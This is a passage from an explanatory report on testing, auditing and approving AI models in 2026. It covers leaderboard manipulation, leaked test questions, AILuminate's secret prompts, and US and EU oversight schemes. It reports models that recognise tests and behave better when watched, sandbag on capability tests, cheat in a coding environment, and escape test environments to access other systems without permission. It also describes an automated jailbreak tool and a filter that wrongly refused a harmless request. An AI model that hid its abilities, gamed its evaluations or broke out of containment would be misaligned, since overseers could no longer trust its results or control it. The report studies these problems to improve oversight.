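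Part of the advantage is luck. The researchers entered the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a supplier that can keep the higher score benefits from that error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

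Arena's estimate is lower, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it says the effect disappears as visitors cast new votes after the release. New votes should correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a version that really does suit the site's visitors better. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may be luck. Arena sees nothing wrong with a supplier using the site to find its best model, but the version that visitors like best may not be the most accurate or the safest.

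The researchers also simulated the effect and got much larger gains, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and only 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the simulated spread of scores arbitrarily, so the real entries are better evidence.

Arena said it would state explicitly that any supplier may test several versions. If a supplier tested more than ten at once, Arena would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score and limit each supplier to perhaps three private versions at a time. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Arena's first reply had missed the main problem, which was that suppliers could quietly drop bad results.

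### The Llama 4 entry

Meta entered a different Llama 4 model in Arena's ranking from the one it released, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The released version came 32nd when Arena added it, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

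Meta had some defence because the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the model's name included "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

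Each result on ECAC's list of cabin-bag scanners applies to one exact configuration, so one version's result would not cover another. Under the same rule, a buyer would have seen that the released model had no result of its own.

### Test questions in the training data

Many language-model tests use a fixed set of questions that anyone can download. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so the questions and answers can get into the training data, whether or not anyone intends it.

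*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to check for leaked test questions. The researchers gave four models a few solved examples from a test, followed by one new question, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. They did this for 20 tests, then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

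| Model | Leaked programming problems (HumanEval) | Leaked school maths problems (GSM8K) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score. That score is probably too low, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But it could also be too high, since a model may have learned from a question that it can't recite in full.

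A better way to measure the effect is to change the questions. MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. To rule that out, a tester would need to test both versions on a model that had certainly never seen the originals.

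Hidden questions can leak too. Terminal-Bench grades a model's work on each task with tests that the model can't see. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden tests. A model trained on music textbooks might guess the usual ranges, so this example is weak evidence of a leak by itself. But in an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, hidden rules appeared in 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

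A developer may not notice that test material has leaked into a model's training data. The developers of the Soofi S model disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) that they had accidentally trained it on material derived from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The material was paraphrased and diluted, so the model's score rose slowly, as it would have with real progress. Outsiders found the problem by inspecting the training data, which they could not have done if the developers had kept it private.

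Developers now search the training data for sequences of words that also appear in their tests. This catches copies but may miss paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) likewise points out that online discussions and partial solutions can still give away the answers after developers remove exact duplicates.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, a non-profit association with companies and academics on its board, runs a safety test called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version in *AILuminate*. This version sends chatbots prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction.

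The 24,000 prompts are divided at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Three outside suppliers wrote them, under contracts that stop the suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret. TSA has a similar arrangement for trace detectors, in which manufacturers get sample items but never see the ones in the formal test.

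MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. The judge is a group of AI models that decide whether each answer is harmful. A developer with a copy could filter out every answer the judge would mark down, and its system would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

A chatbot gets the top grade if no more than 0.1% of its answers are harmful, or 12 in 12,000. The other four grades depend on how it compares with a reference score, taken from the weaker of the two best small models with openly available weights. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. The grades are less precise than they look, because the judge makes enough mistakes that a chatbot's margin of error can span more than one grade.

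MLCommons's rules deal with several of the problems on Chatbot Arena. If a company advertises a result, the system it sells must have the same weights, standing instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Developers may not raise their scores by training a chatbot to refuse whole topics. MLCommons checks compliance by technical means and by asking developers for regular declarations. It can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules, even by accident.

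The test covers only single prompts from people with at most a basic idea of how to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A persistent attacker would do much better. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that revises its prompts automatically. The tool's success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

### Hidden questions on the developer's own servers

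NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers and bars it from contacting a server. Testers usually can't do this with the leading language models, because the developers don't hand over the models. Testers have to send each hidden question to the developer's server, so a single run of AILuminate could give the developer a copy of all 12,000 official prompts. The prompts then stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them or train on them.

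Chatbot Arena has the same problem. According to Singh and colleagues, a supplier that runs its own model receives every question visitors ask it. To see how much this could help, they trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to those on the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The result does suggest that training on one batch of questions helps with another batch of the same kind.

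Arena gets new questions from its visitors every day, so no developer can learn them all in advance. MLCommons has to pay for new prompts. It plans to refresh its test periodically and has reserve prompts it can move into the official set. If a chatbot does much better on the official prompts than on the reserve ones, its developer may have trained on the official ones.

Some hidden tests belong to private companies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of this arrangement, using Scale AI's rankings as one example. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies it ranks. DHS's laboratory has a milder version of this conflict, since it doesn't depend on the manufacturers it helps for its income.

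### Models that recognise a test

An airport scanner responds to how a bag absorbs X-rays and has no information about why the bag is there. A manufacturer could program a machine to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions controls, but someone has to write that program, and an inspector can find it.

A language model may recognize a test without being programmed to do so. An invented company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave may be a clue, and the model has probably been trained on text about such tests. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about whether they were being tested as training to improve their abilities continued.

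Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It makes test results a less reliable guide to how the model behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of test cases. Its chance of getting through 59 cases without a failure is 74%, compared with about 5% if it couldn't recognise tests. Running more cases would not help, because the tester would only get a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

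Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use test results to decide when to release a model and what safeguards it needs, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS.

### How often models notice

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by how often it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models.

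These scores are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the mix of conversations. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The method also assumes that models answer honestly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unprompted.

Another method is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being in a test. Li and colleagues report that the share with such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found them in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. The newer model may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them just as often and mentioned them less.

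The laboratory Neo Research found that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can examine them directly instead of relying on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use the internal activity of any of the six models studied to separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7.

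Anthropic also looks for cases where awareness of being tested affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness appeared to shape a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the test results.

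### Whether it changes what they do

In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt first stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

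In a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic describes suppressing one of a model's internal signals for recognising tests. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, while random changes of the same kind had much less effect. The ordinary test had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Even with the signal suppressed, it misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

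OpenAI has found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests covered long tasks in which the model runs into a warning or restriction and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look more dangerous than they were.

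Telling a model what the test was for changed its results a lot, while telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. The right and wrong purposes moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This might explain peralice's result, since the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

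The best remedy is probably to make tests out of real use. A tester can remove the model's last answer from a real conversation and have the new model write its own. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a simulation of deployment among the company's methods. Such tests still differ from real use because the rest of the conversation contains another model's writing. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, the original model's style still affected whether judges thought the conversation was a test. Outside testers would also need access to users' private conversations, and the most dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use.

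Cam (2026) suggests in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers remove descriptions of particular tests from the training data. This could make models worse at recognising those tests and would also deal with some leaked questions. Cam says the case for removing the descriptions still rests mostly on intuition and needs experiments.

### Deliberate underperformance

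A scanner has to score well to pass, so its manufacturer has no reason to want a bad result. But on tests for dangerous abilities, such as questions about biological weapons, an AI model that scores badly may face fewer restrictions, so its developer could gain by hiding what it can do. The model could also deliberately underperform on its own if it has a goal that a high score would threaten. Researchers call both kinds of underperformance sandbagging.

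*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier studies in which advanced models selectively underperformed on tests when told to, and some did so without being told. The paper tries out a check that psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. If they get only 10 right, they have almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them, because a guesser would score that low less than once in a thousand tests.

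The check failed on small language models. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to do badly, it favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, and chose option E or F 58% of the time. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats that skew as a possible warning sign. A more capable model might not show such an obvious skew.

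A more general method is to ask a model the same questions but describe them in two different ways. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model harmless questions with or without a note saying they were part of a test for dangerous abilities. If the model scores lower with the note, it is probably holding back, because nothing else has changed. The researchers had given this model a reason to underperform, so the experiment shows how to measure sandbagging but not how common it is.

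Testers can also add random noise to a model's internal numbers. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but in earlier work it revealed abilities that a model had been hiding. An outside tester needs the model itself to add noise, but can compare two descriptions through a developer's server.

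## Reviews and audits of frontier AI models in 2026

The United States has no list of approved frontier AI models. Since June 2026, however, its government has reviewed some models before release, and a government directive led a developer to switch off two models already in use. Six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. The European Union regulates frontier models by law.

### The June order

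President Trump set up the reviews in an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary review. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

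A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered by the order. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often leave out the partners and describe the period as 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give access for a single day and still comply.

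A high score on the NSA's benchmarks only marks a model as capable enough to review, so a developer that wants to avoid a review has a reason to make its model underperform on them. The order sets no standard that a reviewed model must meet, and gives nobody the power to refuse a release. It also has no rule for updates, so it is unclear whether a new version of a reviewed model needs another review.

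The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have lawfully created one without authority from an existing or new law.

### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the review framework in early August, but only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

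The known details of the framework come from people briefed at the White House, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

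Limiting employees' access should make it harder to change the model between the test and the release. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. Both measures help ensure that customers get the configuration that was reviewed.

Some open-model developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune (2026). If they are right, the review will work partly like a qualified products list, but without the open entry and disclosed requirements that purchasing law guarantees.

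Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions, but developers still need to know whether the review applies to their models. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the benchmarks classified and publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, above which a developer should expect a review. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as officials update the threshold when smaller models become more capable.

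### Two models switched off

On 12 June the Commerce Department took the government's strongest action against models already in use, relying on export controls rather than the June order. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

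The models can't have failed the finished benchmarks, because the June order was ten days old and its benchmarks were not due until August. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks after the ban, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return the next day, DW reported. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

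The partial return of Mythos 5 resembles the European Commission's first limit on the Smiths scanner. But airports could keep using their scanners, while Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. Those customers could switch to an older model, but any that had built a high-stakes product on Fable 5 would have had to test the replacement first.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are no longer voluntary, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would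 let officials favour one company or punish another. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label it a "supply chain risk".

This concern seems justified. Two cases in one month show that the government can delay or stop a release without publishing a standard, though they don't show how it handles every release. By contrast, a supplier removed from a qualified products list is at least entitled to specific reasons.

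### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested AI models for safety since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it agreed with several leading developers to test their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Officials soon told CAISI to take down its announcement of new testing agreements, a source told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The June order doesn't mention CAISI, though it requires the agencies to consult NIST's director through the Commerce Department.

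CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

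NIST publishes its face recognition test results. If CAISI doesn't publish its results too, officials can still use its tests to spot risks, but a hospital can't use them to choose a model. Reporting to the White House also makes it harder to show that politics didn't influence a result.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to sideline, but wouldn't by itself give it the power to block a model.

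### Auditors by the end of the year

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each should have four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
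- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

The accord had no deadlines until the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on some in December. Each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

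A company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. If the company also writes those standards, a clean audit will show that it followed its own rules, which may be weak. The National Research Council panel gave a similar warning about quality audits of scanner manufacturers. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, which would make the audits more informative.

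The auditors are supposed to judge a company's controls, so their findings could remain useful when the company releases a new model, but a customer couldn't treat them as approval of that model. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

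The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Unlike a laboratory that tests scanners, an outside tester of frontier models has to plan for the product breaking out of the test environment.

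### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive ones, including hiring, border control and running the electricity supply.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider does the check itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied approved technical standards. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the assessment the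 law already requires for the product.

Providers must also register most systems with sensitive purposes in an EU database. Many of its entries will rest on the provider's own assessment, so a buyer could not use the database as a qualified products list without checking whether anyone else had tested the system.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. The rule is similar to the FDA's change plans and has the same weakness when the manufacturer tests its own updates. The European version may be weaker, because a provider that assessed its own system can also decide that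 a change isn't substantial, even if no regulator has approved the plan.

The EU AI Act doesn't require general-purpose models to pass a conformity assessment before release. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, but developers don't have to wait for one before releasing a model.

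The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Like the 30% limit for encryption modules, this threshold is easier to check than the modification's effect on safety, but a company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

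The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

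### State laws and private verifiers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. Both laws mainly regulate what a company does and discloses, and each state can fine companies that break its law.

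Some campaigners want states to authorise independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI products or developers against goals set by the government. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies to certify AI models and applications. The developer of a certified product would have had a defence if sued over injury or damage the product caused. The bill did not pass that year.

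The defence would give developers a reason to volunteer, as the SAFETY Act does for sellers of anti-terrorism products. But developers could choose the most lenient verifier, and verifiers would depend on developers' fees. The attorney general could have withdrawn a bad verifier's designation, although probably only after noticing that the products it certified were unsafe.

In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

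### Proposals for stronger checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing. It calls for independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as a model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

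They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and they want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Level 2 audits require more access to confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

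Stating the level on the report would help buyers, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. Evolv's customers would have benefited from a similar label on its test results. Under the proposal, auditors would also have to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain business from the plan, though this doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

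Brundage and colleagues accept that a finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". They therefore propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use software to monitor smaller changes continuously.

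This is probably the best answer to frequent updates in any of the current proposals. Choosing the assumptions is the hard part. If every update cancels a finding, customers will rarely have a current one, but if only major releases cancel it, a small update could remove a safeguard while the finding remains valid on paper. Someone also has to tell customers when a finding has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, which would give a lapse some practical effect.

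*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, addresses the narrower problem of theft. It defines five security levels for the files that make up a trained model, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The levels describe a company's security, not the model's behavior, but they matter for approval because a thief could run a stolen model without the filters that the tester examined.

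The think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting. This would close the main gap in the June order, which is that a developer can decline to take part. It would need a clear legal basis and enough testers to avoid a queue like the one for encryption modules.

### Which schemes can withdraw a model

Several of these schemes could find a serious fault in a model, but few could stop people from using it:

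| Scheme | What it judges | Who judges it | After a change | Can it withdraw a model in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | A model before release | Federal officials | No published rule | No |
| Export controls | Who may have access to a model | Commerce Department | Department can revise the controls | In effect, yes |
| September accord | A company's controls | An auditor the company hires | Monitoring continues | No |
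| EU high-risk rules | A system with a stated purpose | Usually the provider | New assessment if the change is substantial | Yes |
| EU general-purpose rules | A model and how its developer handles risks | The developer, with checks by the Commission | Duties continue | Yes |
| SB 813, early version | A model or application | A private verifier | Verifier monitors it | No, only its certificate |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A system at lower levels, a company at higher ones | An independent auditor | Findings can lapse | No |
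| RAND's security levels | A company's protection of its models | No set assessor | No set rule | No |

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority that finds a dangerous system breaking them can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the system away from existing users or disables it. The authority can also act against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still poses a risk. This helps protect against a bad standard, which may have been the problem with Europe's cabin-bag scanners.

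Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept a binding promise to fix it. Unlike the American export controls, these powers come from a published law about AI, and a developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

American export controls are faster, as their effect on Anthropic's customers showed, but they restrict who can access a technology and aren't designed to judge whether it is safe. They would be poorly suited to a model that gave dangerous medical advice to Americans. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some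 of these issues.

Neither approach works well on open models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. The EU could stop a developer from offering further downloads and order businesses to stop using the model, but anyone who ignored the order would still have a working copy. Refusing to approve an open model is fully effective only before release, but the American framework leaves open models out of its pre-release review.

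## Could a whole AI model be put on such a list?

None of the American or European schemes of 2026 gives buyers a list of tested models to choose from. The idea is strongest if it copies the airport lists closely. An official laboratory would test one exact configuration of a model, using hidden test material, and hospitals, power companies and government agencies could use only listed configurations for high-stakes work. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

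| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example AI, Alder 3 |
| Weights | Digital fingerprint of the files, and the numerical precision at which they run |
| System instructions | Version 14 |
| Tools | Web search, and running code in a closed environment. No email or payments |
| Safeguards | Request filter 5.2 and answer filter 3.1, at stated alarm thresholds |
| Limits on effort | 30 minutes of computing per request, and one copy of the model per task |
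| Permitted uses | Research, drafting and programming for identified business customers. No control of laboratory or industrial equipment |
| Standard | General-purpose models, 2026 edition |
| Valid until | 31 May 2027 |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the system instructions are the standing orders it gets before a user types anything. Most of these lines have a counterpart in ECAC's entries for scanners, but the limits on effort don't. Many models do better with more computing time per answer, and a company can run many copies on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, question whether hundreds of small models working together are any less dangerous than one large one. Testing a single copy with a short time limit wouldn't answer that question.

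The line for safeguards can be incomplete too. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite a genomics program in another programming language. A filter rejected this harmless request, and the service offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A customer of a listed service could get answers from a second model, so the entry would have to name that model too.

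A bigger problem is that business customers often write their own system instructions and connect their own tools. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, so an entry that left these choices open would cover combinations that nobody has tested. The entry could instead specify the tools and instructions, but it would then cover only one finished product, such as an assistant for hospital pharmacists. That would exclude much of what customers want to do with a general-purpose model, which is useful largely because they can adapt it.

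### What the standard could specify

A standard for explosives detectors specifies a material, a minimum mass, a range of densities and a required detection rate. A comparable standard for AI models would have to define harmful help precisely enough for two laboratories to agree on whether a model had given it. Officials could let a model pass either because it lacks a dangerous ability or because its safeguards keep people from using that ability.

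The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological weapons attack, some with the model's help and some without. A standard could limit how much the model may raise their success rate. But such trials need many people. If 10% of novices succeed without the model, testers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model doubles this rate.

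The standard could also list types of request that the safeguards must block, but that list would never be complete. Someone could split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. A trial with novices also shows little about how much the model would help a trained biologist.

Cyberattacks are easier to measure, because a model either breaks into a test computer or doesn't. A standard could fix the target network, the tools and the time allowed. Deciding what result to accept is harder, since a hospital's security staff want a model that is good at finding flaws. A cyber standard would therefore probably have to control who can use this skill instead of capping it. Testers would also need to replace the targets regularly as software makers fix old flaws and attackers find new ones.

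Some of the clearest rules would be for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. A standard could state which files, accounts and websites an agent may use in each test, and a program could check the logs for violations. This check would catch an agent that used a password it had come across by chance. It wouldn't catch every harmful action, because an agent with permission to tidy a database can still delete the wrong records. Testers can stage only the situations they think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

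Officials could therefore write a usable standard for each of these dangers. But a novice in a simulation is only a rough substitute for a real threat, unlike a bag containing a known mass of explosive, which is the threat itself.

### Rare and severe failures

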